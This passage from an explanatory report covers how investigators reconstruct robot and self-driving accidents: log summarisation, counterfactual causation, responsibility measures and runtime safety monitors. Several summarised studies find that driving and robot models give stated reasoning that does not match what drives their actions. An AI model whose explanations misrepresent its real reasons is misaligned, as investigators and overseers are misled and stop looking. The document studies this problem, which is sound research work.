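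CEMA had an advantage in these tests because the car's planner already worked by simulating what might happen next. To explain a learned policy in the same way, investigators would have to run the simulation with the same version of the policy that was in use during the incident.

Members of the same Edinburgh group have since let a language model choose which alternatives to simulate. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents their system, AXIS. The model can add or remove a vehicle, change how one behaves, or look up what one was doing at a given time. It uses the result to draft an explanation and choose the next query, for up to ten rounds.

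The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with an expert's. AXIS raised the average score for all five models, for instance from 3.59 to 4.23 for OpenAI's o4-mini. But no people judged the explanations, and the published scores come from the round with the best-rated explanation. An investigator couldn't identify that round this way, because they would have no expert's explanation to compare against. One model sometimes removed an irrelevant vehicle late in the process and then based its whole explanation on the result.

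### Turning a robot's log into prose

Language models can also work from a robot's records without a simulator. *REFLECT* (2023) describes an early system of this kind, which condenses data from several sensors into a layered summary. The top layer might list the stages of a job, such as fetching a cup and filling it, and a lower layer the events within each stage. The system then asks a language model a series of questions to find out what went wrong. A planning program can use the resulting explanation to correct the robot's plan and finish the job. This also tests the explanation in practice, because a wrong one will often lead to a correction that fails.

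Many robots already produce suitable records. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used software framework in which the programs for a robot's camera, map and wheels exchange messages. Developers can save these messages to a file with the time of each one. A warehouse manager could then use a language model to summarise the file, and ask it in plain English when cart B stopped reporting its position.

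However, the language model took no part in the robot's decision. It infers a reason afterwards from the log, and if the log doesn't contain the reason, it may produce one that is merely plausible. The method is therefore likely to work best for faults that leave clear traces, such as a dropped connection or an object that slipped from the gripper.

### Models that write their reasons before acting

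Some newer systems seem to avoid this weakness because one model produces both the reasons and the action. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and text into movements, and several driving and robot models from 2025 and 2026 write out their reasoning before they act. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a driving model that writes a "chain of causation", a short text that links a decision to its causes, such as stopping because a pedestrian is on the crossing. The developers trained the model on examples of these texts, then used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, the planned path and the match between the two.

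Nothing in this design forces the model to act on what it has written. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part of Alpamayo that plans the path receives the processed images and the car's recent motion as well as the text. It could brake because of the pedestrian in the image without using the sentence about the pedestrian. Reasoning also takes time, and *ThinkingVLA* (2026), which presents a robot model that reasons in words and images, notes that the model can skip some of it. An investigator may then find no stated reason for the decision in question.

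Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which gives the real reason for an action, from functional reasoning, which improves the action whether or not it is faithful. They compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving samples, and an annotator judged whether the stated reasoning fitted each scene. The later version often planned a better path even when its stated reasoning was no better, or was worse. Good driving is therefore weak evidence that the stated reasons are the real ones.

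### Changing the text to see whether the action changes

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by altering the reasoning and keeping everything else the same. *Fast ECoT* (2025) stops the robot's reasoning after only some of the steps and measures how far the resulting action differs from the one the robot chooses after all of them. If the difference is small, the missing steps contributed little.

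In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the text altogether. They tested three driving models in a simulator, and ORION looked the most faithful at first. Its stated intention matched its action 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. They then took a text ORION had produced while braking and fed it to the model at every step of a drive along an empty road. They repeated the drive with scrambled and meaningless versions of the text.

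| Text fed to ORION | Steps at which it planned to travel less far | Average change in planned distance over 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own braking text | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION responded to the text but not to its meaning. The text and ORION's actions probably matched in ordinary driving because both depended on the same images. Anyone who only compared the two would have concluded that the text explained the driving.

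Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of Alpamayo-R1, did much better. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text describing a car ahead when the road was empty, the model slowed down, travelling 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds than in normal runs. Inserting the model's own text had no clear effect, so the substitution itself can't explain the braking. But the model had learned from real roads, and the simulator's unfamiliar images may have made it rely on the text more than usual, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of the effect as an upper limit.

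Other researchers have reached different conclusions about the same model. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a test with texts that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical whenever the model could use camera images or its recent motion, and the report calls the reasoning "functionally decorative". In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasoning of four driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5, and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. Changing the meaning moved the planned path much less than blanking out the cameras did.

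By contrast, in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) improved Alpamayo 1.5's driving by changing only its reasoning text. They trained a second program to detect reasoning that was going wrong and steer it towards a correct version. In 300 difficult simulated scenes, the share with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 scenes it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

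The groups may disagree partly because they measured different things. Manalu and colleagues compared single planned paths, and *CausalDriveBench* seems to have done the same, while the other two groups also let the car keep driving. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, the text about a car shortened the planned path by only 0.39 metres over two seconds, but the effect grew as the car kept replanning. The difference in measurement can't be the whole explanation, because *CausalDriveBench* found no measurable influence of the text. For now, investigators should not assume that Alpamayo 1.5's text explains a particular manoeuvre unless they have tested that manoeuvre.

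Karnik and colleagues' results for a robot arm are less ambiguous. They studied DeepThinkVLA, which writes new reasoning before each short burst of movement. When the reasoning included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in 76.1%. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, because the arm could still have been on its way to the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain. In a separate test of 100 simulated tasks, the arm succeeded in 86% with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish instead, and 91% with no reasoning. These differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the reasoning helped.

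### False explanations and changed policies

The main objection to self-explanation is that a fluent explanation can be false, and these experiments support this. A false explanation may be worse than none if investigators believe it and stop looking. The problem is worse with adaptive systems because they can change after an incident. If cart B has learned from the collision, it may explain sensibly what it would do now, but not why it pushed the rack.

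Some developers respond by training models to be consistent. Foutter and colleagues built a program that checks five links in a driving model's output, including whether the description fits the scene and whether the planned path fits the stated justification. They used the results as a training reward. Another language model judged that 61.4% of the trained model's outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to plan accurate paths. The average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

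They then added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 road images. Their model recognised the hazard and responded because of it in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes compared with three, too few to show a real difference. Foutter and colleagues also acknowledge that consistency can't prove faithfulness. A faithful model will be consistent, but a consistent model may still choose its action without using the text.

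Another response is to make the action depend on the text. *Do What You Say* (2025) is about the gap between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. Karnik and colleagues describe its method as selecting candidate actions that follow a fixed written plan. The plan then helps determine the action, and a log of the rejected candidates would be useful evidence, but investigators would still not know why the model wrote that plan.

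Changed policies are an easier problem, at least if someone prepares for them. Text that a model wrote before acting, and that a recorder saved at the time, comes from the policy that acted, however much the robot has learned since. An answer the robot composes a week later comes from whatever policy it has by then. Methods that rely on simulation need a saved copy of the old policy.

Investigators who have both versions can compare them. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a program that lets one policy act and checks what another policy would have done in each situation. It records where the two disagree, then swaps their roles. Investigators could use it to see whether cart B's present policy would also have pushed the rack. If so, the present policy's explanation deserves more weight, although two policies can choose the same action for different reasons.

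An explanation is probably most useful as a lead that investigators can check. Manalu and colleagues tested explanations by erasing the objects that the driving models had named as reasons, along with their shadows and reflections, from the camera images and running the models again. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo 1.5 alone. Investigators could do the same with the images from an incident. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard, another car runs into it, and the robotaxi's explanation mentions a pedestrian. If the same model brakes just as hard with the pedestrian erased, the investigators need to look for another reason.

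## Computing causes and degrees of responsibility

Investigators can also test whether an action made a difference to the harm by changing one thing and rerunning the situation. In the warehouse, they might ask whether the rack would have fallen if cart A had not pushed it. The answer is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened in the same case had something been different. Some computer scientists argue that investigators can calculate such answers from a model of the incident.

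This approach suits robots better than people because a cart's policy is a program. An engineer with the right version can rerun it with altered inputs and see what it does, which isn't possible with a human driver's decision. People must also write down their assumptions to do the calculation, so the cart maker and the monitor's supplier can argue about a particular equation rather than about blame in general. The result still depends on whether the model is right.

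### Writing the incident as equations

The usual model for a group of robots is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is decentralised because each agent chooses for itself, and partially observable because no agent sees everything. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the present actions. The model has these parts:

- a set of states, such as the possible positions of the carts, the rack and the worker
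- n agents, whose choices at one moment form a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ)
- transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance that state s turns into state s′ when the agents take joint action a
- observation probabilities Ω(s, o), the chance that the agents receive the observations o = (o₁, …, oₙ) in state s
- a probability for each starting state, and a number of time steps T

Each agent i also has an information state Iᵢ, which holds whatever it uses to decide, such as recent sensor readings and a stored map. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | Iᵢ) gives the probability of each action in that information state. The information state can include what cart B learned that week, so the model can represent agents that learn, provided investigators know what the cart had learned by the time of the accident.

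A Dec-POMDP gives the probabilities of what happens next, but it can't determine what would have happened in a particular incident because it doesn't separate the role of chance in that incident from everything else. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, therefore rewrite the Dec-POMDP as a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and random noise. The noise variables, written U, contain all the randomness. Each equation below has its own function g and its own independent noise.

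| Equation | Meaning in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, U) | Where the rack is now depends on where it was, on the pushes, and on chance, such as how the load was sitting |
| Oₜ = g(Sₜ, U) | A cart's reading depends on the true positions and on sensor noise |
| Iᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Aᵢ,ₜ₋₁, Oᵢ,ₜ, U) | What a cart knows depends on what it knew before, what it just did and what it now senses |
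| Aᵢ,ₜ = g(Iᵢ,ₜ, U) | What a cart does depends on what it knows, and on chance if its policy is random |

Once the value of every noise variable U is fixed, the equations produce exactly one history, so changing an action while keeping the same noise produces exactly one alternative history.

### Three steps to a counterfactual

Suppose 10% of the monitor's messages to the carts get lost, and investigators want to know whether a halt command would have stopped the carts.

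They first infer the noise from the record. Both carts logged a routine message from the monitor in the same second, so the link was working. They then replace the monitor's equation with the fixed value "halt", regardless of what the monitor's program would have chosen. Finally, they solve all the equations again with the inferred noise, including those for how each cart responds, and find that the carts would almost certainly have stopped.

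A general forecast would have given a 90% chance. The answer here differs because the routine message is evidence about the link at that moment. If neither cart had logged such a message, the answer would have stayed at 90%. The quality of a counterfactual therefore depends partly on log entries that would have seemed unimportant at the time.

### Which actions were causes

The simplest definition of a cause is the but-for test, which lawyers use and why-because analysis applies to each link between events. A set of one or more actions is a but-for cause of an outcome if the actions and the outcome both happened, the outcome would not have happened had those actions been different, and changing only some of them would not have prevented it.

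For the warehouse, let A and B stand for the two pushes and N for the monitor's failure to send a halt. Assume that a halt would have stopped both carts in time. Then

harm = (A or B) and N

and all three were true. Without A, cart B still topples the rack. Without B, cart A does. Without N, both carts stop and the rack stays up. When investigators test one action at a time, only the monitor's silence is a but-for cause, and each cart's maker can truthfully argue that the rack would have fallen anyway. The two pushes do pass the test as a set, since the rack would have stood if neither cart had pushed.

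The but-for test has more trouble when one cause acts before another can. Suppose cart A topples the rack, and cart B arrives a second later and stops because the rack is already down. Cart A brought the rack down, but its push fails the test because without it cart B would have toppled the rack a second later. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, describe the standard version of this puzzle, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first rock to arrive shatters it. They suggest thinking of the children as a car's autopilot and the human who oversees it.

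Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a family of definitions to deal with such cases. The most recent comes from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A set of actions X is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set W of other facts such that, if investigators freeze W at its actual values and change X, the outcome does not happen.
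3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The frozen facts are called the contingency. If nothing is frozen, so that W is empty, the definition reduces to the but-for test. In the version with the late cart, investigators can freeze the fact that cart B stopped. If they then remove cart A's push, the rack stands, so the push was an actual cause.

Freezing doesn't separate the carts in the original case, where both pushed at once. With cart B's push frozen, the rack falls whatever cart A does. The two actual causes are therefore the monitor's silence and the pair of pushes, and each push is only part of a cause. Halpern expects this, since what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under the modified definition. He concedes in the same paper that no definition can be convincingly proved "right", and that the most one can show is that a definition is useful.

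### Degrees and shares

A list of causes does not distinguish the monitor from the pair of pushes, although preventing the harm would have taken one change of behaviour by the monitor or two by the carts. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility that reflects this difference. For each actual cause in which an agent takes part, investigators calculate m/k, where m is the number of the agent's own actions in the cause and k is the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency. The agent's degree is the largest of these values, or 0 if it took part in no cause. The monitor acted alone, so its degree is 1/1, or 1. Each cart contributed one of two pushes, so its degree is 1/2.

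These degrees add up to 2, so they can't be shares. To divide responsibility into shares, researchers often use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result among those who produced it. They take each of the six orders in which the three agents could change their choices one after another, and credit the agent whose change averts the harm. The monitor gets the credit in the four orders where it comes first or second. In the other two, the credit goes to the cart that changes second, because the harm is averted once both carts have changed. The shares are therefore 4/6 for the monitor and 1/6 for each cart.

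| Agent | But-for cause on its own? | Chockler–Halpern degree | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
| Cart A | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Cart B | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The three columns measure different things. The but-for test identifies the single change that would have been enough to prevent the accident, which helps an engineer decide what to repair first. A degree of 1/2 means that cart A's push would have been decisive if one other thing, cart B's push, had been different. The Shapley share measures how much of the power to prevent the accident each agent held, but neither it nor the other two columns give a share of the damages.

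Shapley shares also depend on which agents the investigators count. Cart A was in the aisle only because the planner had rerouted it. If the planner is added as a fourth agent, changing the monitor alone would avert the harm, as would changing cart B together with either cart A or the planner. The shares become 7/12 for the monitor, 1/4 for cart B, and 1/12 each for cart A and the planner. Cart A's share has halved and cart B's has risen by half, though nothing about the accident has changed. A firm that wanted to lower its Shapley share would therefore have a reason to dispute the list of agents. Under the Chockler–Halpern measure, the planner gets a degree of 1/2 and the other three agents' degrees stay the same.

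Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend Shapley shares to cases where the outcome is partly chance. Two vehicles approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If it had braked, the first vehicle would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. Even if both had braked, there was a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance of a crash, so only 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 is left to attribute. The calculation averages over the two orders in which the vehicles could join the group that doesn't brake:

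- first vehicle: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second vehicle: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first vehicle gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. That seems reasonable as a judgment of the choice not to brake. But the calculation uses the chances before the crash and ignores any recorded evidence about the road that day. If tyre marks proved that the second vehicle was on dry tarmac, investigators would want to infer the noise before calculating the shares.

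All these measures become less informative as the number of agents grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions combine to cause harm, no single step is decisive, and the harm can be attributed only to the group as a whole. Suppose forty carts each leave slightly too little room and together block an exit, which would have stayed clear if any ten had left more. Each cart then has a degree of responsibility of 1/10 and a Shapley share of 1/40. Both numbers are correct, but a manager deciding what to fix would do better to examine the spacing rule.

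### Agents that react to one another

In the simple warehouse case, neither cart had time to respond to the other. Robots that do respond to each other create a difficulty for the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a story about poison.

A bodyguard suspects someone will try to poison a diner and can put an antidote into either the water or the wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the diner dies. By the but-for test, the assassin's action was a cause and the bodyguard's was not, because the assassin would have poisoned the water if the antidote had gone into the wine. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice is also a cause. The definition allows investigators to hold the assassin's action fixed at poisoning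 the wine, in which case the diner would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote into the wine. But in that scenario, the assassin sees the antidote go into the wine and poisons the wine anyway.

The same mistake is easy to make with robots. Suppose cart B always takes whichever lane cart A leaves free, so moving cart A would make cart B change lanes too. An investigator who moves cart A to the other lane but holds cart B's route fixed may mistakenly conclude that cart A caused a collision with a worker in cart B's lane, or could have prevented one.

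The but-for test gives an odd result in a different story. An assassin has two chances to poison a diner's water and will use either one unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the diner dies. Changing only the first action would not have saved the diner, because the assassin would have used the second chance. The smallest set of actions that passes the but-for test therefore includes both the poisoning and the later decision to leave the water alone, though it is odd to call that decision part of a cause of death.

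Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two properties for a definition of actual cause. Under *counterfactual eligibility*, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the alternative history as it did in the actual one. The assassin left the water alone because it was already poisoned. In the alternative history the water is clean, so leaving it alone belongs to the contingency, not the cause. Under *actual cause–witness minimality*, the cause and its contingency must together contain nothing unnecessary. This rules out the bodyguard, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the diner.

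Their own definition has both properties. It starts from a but-for cause. Within that cause, the actions that the agents took with unchanged information form the actual cause, and the rest become the contingency. To apply the definition, investigators need a record of each agent's information and actions at each step.

The paper also identifies an awkward incentive in the Chockler–Halpern degree. The assassin who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because two actions have to change, while one who would have tried only once has a degree of 1. Likewise, a cart that would have kept pushing until the rack fell counts as less responsible than one that would have pushed once. Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving an agent's own contingency actions out of k, which gives both assassins a degree of 1. They also let the degree reflect all the causes in which an agent takes part,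 not only the one that gives the highest value.

To see how much these differences matter, they used a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Each of four players holds cards numbered from 1 up. In every round a prize card is turned up, each player plays a card, and the team with the higher total takes the prize. The researchers simulated 250 games that one team of two agents failed to win, and calculated which of those agents' plays had caused the failure. Hands ranged from four to eight cards.

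The outcome of even a simple game can have many causes. In one five-card game, all four players matched the prize every time and drew 0–0, and 19 minimal sets of changes would each have won it for the agents. In at least half of the six-card games, where the two agents made 12 plays between them, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition included two or more plays that fail the eligibility test, and the but-for definition included three or more.

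When the agents' degrees of responsibility were corrected for violations of minimality and eligibility, the largest combined change for both agents ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method used to calculate the degrees. These figures come from the game with the largest change for each method, so they don't describe a typical game. The minimality correction changed the Chockler–Halpern degree in only one of the 250 games, but that degree was the most sensitive to the eligibility correction. Two investigators with identical evidence could therefore reach quite different numbers because they had chosen different definitions.

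### Random processes and unanswerable questions

Those calculations assume that investigators know the equations and the noise. But when a process is random, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the right equations.

Suppose long testing has shown that a rack falls after half of all pushes from the left and half of all pushes from the right. In the accident, a cart pushes the rack from the left and it falls. The tests cannot show whether a push from the right would also have toppled it, because two different models predict the same test results. In the first model, the rack falls whenever its load is loose. The load was therefore loose that day, and the rack would have fallen either way. In the second, the rack falls whenever it is pushed in the direction in which it already leans. It was therefore leaning to the right, and a push from the right would have left it standing. Statisticians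 call such a counterfactual non-identifiable. More test pushes of the same kind could not settle it, because nobody can push the same rack from both sides at the same moment, but physical evidence of a lean or a loose load could.

Many researchers get round the problem by assuming a Gumbel-Max model. For each possible next state s, the model adds a random number Uₛ, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after Emil Gumbel, to the logarithm of that state's probability. The state with the highest total is the one that occurs:

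next state = the s with the largest value of log P(s) + Uₛ

Investigators infer the values of Uₛ that fit the record, substitute the changed action's probabilities, and see which state now has the highest value. This gives them a definite probability for each alternative outcome. It also guarantees counterfactual stability, meaning that a changed action can replace the observed outcome with another only if it raises the other outcome's probability relative to the observed one. This rule excludes the possibility of a lean without any evidence from the rack, though it sounds sensible. Pushes from the two sides have the same probabilities, so under Gumbel-Max the rack would certainly have fallen.

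In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) give an example that asks where a three-state process would have gone from a different starting state. The causal models that fit the data allow any probability from 0 to 1 for each of two destinations, whereas Gumbel-Max gives 0.35 and 0.65. Lally et al. prefer to report the lowest and highest probabilities across all compatible models.

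A range from 0 to 1 is correct but useless, so the paper narrows it by assuming counterfactual stability and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the alternative history, and that an outcome can't become more likely there if it was possible but didn't happen. In the paper's example, the range then shrinks to exactly 0.4 and 0.6, and the Gumbel-Max answer falls outside it. These bounds are safer than a single assumed model, but they still rule out the leaning rack, which violates both assumptions.

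Investigators also have to estimate the ordinary probabilities from limited data. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) address both kinds of uncertainty together in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. In one test, they used recorded runs in a simulated grid to estimate the score that a different policy, whose true average was 333, would have earned.

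| Basis for the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated runs | 183 | 398 |
| 1,000,000 simulated runs | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

Most of the range remains even when the probabilities are known exactly, because the causal model is still unknown. A fleet operator who records ten times as much ordinary driving will reduce only the smaller part of the uncertainty.

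The same paper includes a method for finding the fewest actions that would have had to change to secure a better result under every compatible model. Gumbel-Max often underestimated this number. The experiments involved one decision-maker at a time, but the finding probably applies to fleets too. An agent's degree of responsibility rises as the number of necessary changes falls, so an investigator who relied on Gumbel-Max might overstate that responsibility. The number of necessary changes also depends on which result investigators consider. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most alternative histories, but reaching the goal in most of them required changing two.

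### The cost of the search

Finding every actual cause means trying many combinations of changes. Ten carts that each make one decision a second make 600 decisions in a minute. If each decision has three alternatives, there are 1,800 ways to change one decision and about 433 billion ways to change four, and each combination needs its own rerun. Du and Chen, whose auditing method uses the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, therefore limit the search to a small part of the incident.

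Triantafyllou and Radanovic reduce the work with Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from game-playing programs. Their program builds a set of changes one at a time, favors changes that have looked promising, and skips any set that only adds to one already known to be enough. An exhaustive search of one game of Euchre, a card game, with ten cards each could take more than 10 billion steps, while the tree search found the exact degrees of responsibility in at most 420,000. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), which applies these ideas to machines controlled by software, approximates responsibility by sampling random events.

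Faster search doesn't solve the problem of unknown noise. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic withheld the noise from their program, it drew ten settings of the noise consistent with the record and averaged the degrees it found. In more than 75% of runs, no agent's degree was off by more than 0.25. An error of 0.25 is large when the monitor's degree is 1 and each cart's is 1/2. They conclude that if the record contains too little information about the noise, even unlimited computing power won't yield the exact degrees.

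They mention warehouse robots as a possible use, but they tested only card games, which have fixed rules and few legal moves. A cart moves through continuous space, so somebody has to decide how finely to divide its movements before either method can work.

### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can have a large effect on an outcome solely by changing what someone else does. If the Austin robotaxi's question about the school bus had been worded differently, the vehicle might have remained stopped, but only because the remote assistant might have answered differently. An investigator who reports only the total effect of the wording hides the assistant's role in the outcome.

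Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, measure how much of an effect passes through a chosen agent. Their main example is a simulated hospital patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI system recommends treatments, and a clinician can override them. The patient dies after the AI recommended treatment C, and investigators ask about treatment E. They compare three histories:

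1. The AI recommends E, and everyone responds naturally.
2. The AI recommends C, as it really did.
3. The AI acts exactly as it really did, but the clinician does whatever they would have done in the history with E.

The effect that passes through the clinician, which is the difference in outcome between the last history and what really happened, was often large. In one setting, where the simulated clinician trusted the AI fairly well, some changes to the AI's actions would have raised the chance of success by more than 0.8. For close to 40% of those changes, the effect through the clinician alone exceeded 0.75. In those cases, a better recommendation would have worked largely by prompting the clinician to act differently, so describing the original recommendation simply as a bad treatment would be misleading.

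The method needs its own assumption, noise monotonicity, to produce a single answer. This means that the possible values of each variable have a fixed order, and more noise can only move the variable up that order. When the researchers deliberately used a wrong order, the estimates were sometimes much less accurate.

Effects measured separately for each agent don't add up to the total effect, because the agents also respond to one another. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024), the sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from the total by as much as 95%. The paper therefore separates the effect that passes through the agents' later actions from the effect that passes through the state of the world, in this case the patient's body. It then divides the agents' part between them using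 the Shapley value.

In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10 and the treatment failed. If the clinician had instead given drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. Of that effect, 54.4% came through the patient's condition and 45.6% through what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards.

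Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this split to assign blame more finely. A clinician should know how a drug affects a patient, but may be unable to predict how an unfamiliar version of the AI will respond. If investigators exclude the part of the effect that passes through the AI, the clinician bears 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it. People still have to judge what the clinician could have foreseen, because the calculation gives only the percentages. The same judgment is needed in the warehouse, where the planner's supplier could hardly have predicted a route that cart B had learned only that week.

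## Monitoring the system and limiting what may change in use

Cart B's route was hard to foresee, and is now hard to reconstruct, because the cart learned it while working. Some engineers therefore prefer to build systems that leave investigators less to infer after an accident. They would freeze a robot's learning or keep it within fixed bounds, save every version of its software, and have a separate program check stated safety rules while the robot works. Investigators would then know which policy acted and whether it broke a rule. Unlike a recorder, the checking program can also prevent some accidents.

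### Rules that a program can check

A runtime monitor is a program that checks data from a running system against a rule. Engineers often write rules for robots in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. An STL rule combines a comparison, such as "the distance is at least 1.2 metres", with operators such as "always" or "within five seconds".

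STL gives each rule a verdict and a score, called its robustness. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a software library that calculates this score. For a single comparison, the robustness is the margin between the measured value and the limit. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over the whole period, and "eventually" takes the largest. A negative score means the system broke the rule.

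Suppose that carts A and B must always stay at least 1.2 metres apart, and a sensor measures the distance once a second.

| Time | Distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m | +0.8 m |
| 1 s | 1.6 m | +0.4 m |
| 2 s | 1.1 m | −0.1 m |
| 3 s | 1.3 m | +0.1 m |

The robustness is min(0.8, 0.4, −0.1, 0.1) = −0.1 metres. The carts came at least 10 centimetres too close, and the record shows the breach at the two-second reading. They may have come closer between readings, which this monitor would not have detected.

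Rules that require a reaction are harder to check while the system is running. Suppose the zone monitor must send a halt within five seconds whenever two carts enter the same aisle. A program checking this rule can't report a breach as soon as the carts enter, because the halt may still come. Yamaguchi and colleagues' library waits until the five seconds are over before giving a verdict. This delay is acceptable for an auditor, but the verdict may come too late to protect the worker.

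A system can also satisfy such a rule only because the situation it covers never arose. If no two carts share an aisle all month, the log will show no violations, but it won't show whether the zone monitor works. Yamaguchi and colleagues include a version of STL that separates a system's inputs from its outputs, which makes these cases detectable. An auditor should therefore check how often the situation arose as well as how often the system broke the rule.

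### Blocking an unsafe command

Some monitors can also intervene. Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026), in *ROSMonitoring in Action*, tested one on a simulated robot with a wheeled base and an arm. One software package drove the base and another planned the arm's movements, and neither had enough information about what the other was doing. The monitor let the robot start driving only if its arm was folded or in a carrying position. During a drive, it blocked new commands to move the arm or open the gripper.

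In one scenario, the robot was carrying a box and had driven two metres of a five-metre trip when it received a command to open its gripper. It dropped the box when run without the monitor, but with the monitor it kept the gripper closed and drove on. Adding the monitor required no changes to either software package, which matters for a warehouse where the carts and the planner come from different firms. But the rule applied to commands, so it would not have prevented a drop caused by a mechanical fault in the gripper.

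The monitor can reject a command before the robot accepts it and notify the program that sent it. To stop a command the robot has already accepted, the monitor must cancel it, because hiding the robot's progress messages would leave the robot moving. The monitor also labels each event with its command's identifier, so investigators can trace a command from request to rejection or completion.

These checks typically delayed each command by 5 to 8 milliseconds when one pair of programs exchanged commands, which hardly matters on a drive lasting a minute. In the largest test, 400 very short commands took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9, but they only generated lists of numbers, so ordinary driving would not slow down tenfold. Paltrinieri and Ferrando sent the commands one at a time. In a busy fleet, many robots' checks could queue for the same connection, and the delay might itself become a hazard.

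### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

Engineers can't write a rule for every scene a robot may meet, so some add a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. They run the training images through the robot's policy network and save a summary of the network's internal activity for each one. In use, the monitor compares the summary for a new image with the saved ones and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.

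The threshold is hard to choose. If 1% of ordinary images exceed it, a camera that takes ten images a second will produce 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces that number but delays the response. The monitor can also raise an alarm at an unfamiliar scene that is harmless and miss a serious mistake in a familiar one. Waymo's vehicles had already stopped or begun to stop for the school buses when the software wrongly decided to move on, so such a monitor might have raised no alarm.

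### A simple controller that takes over

When a monitor finds a problem, the system needs a safe fallback. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes Simplex, a common design with three parts: a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally developed Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the two controllers don't need the same abilities. A cart's learned controller might plan routes and avoid people, while its safe controller only brakes.

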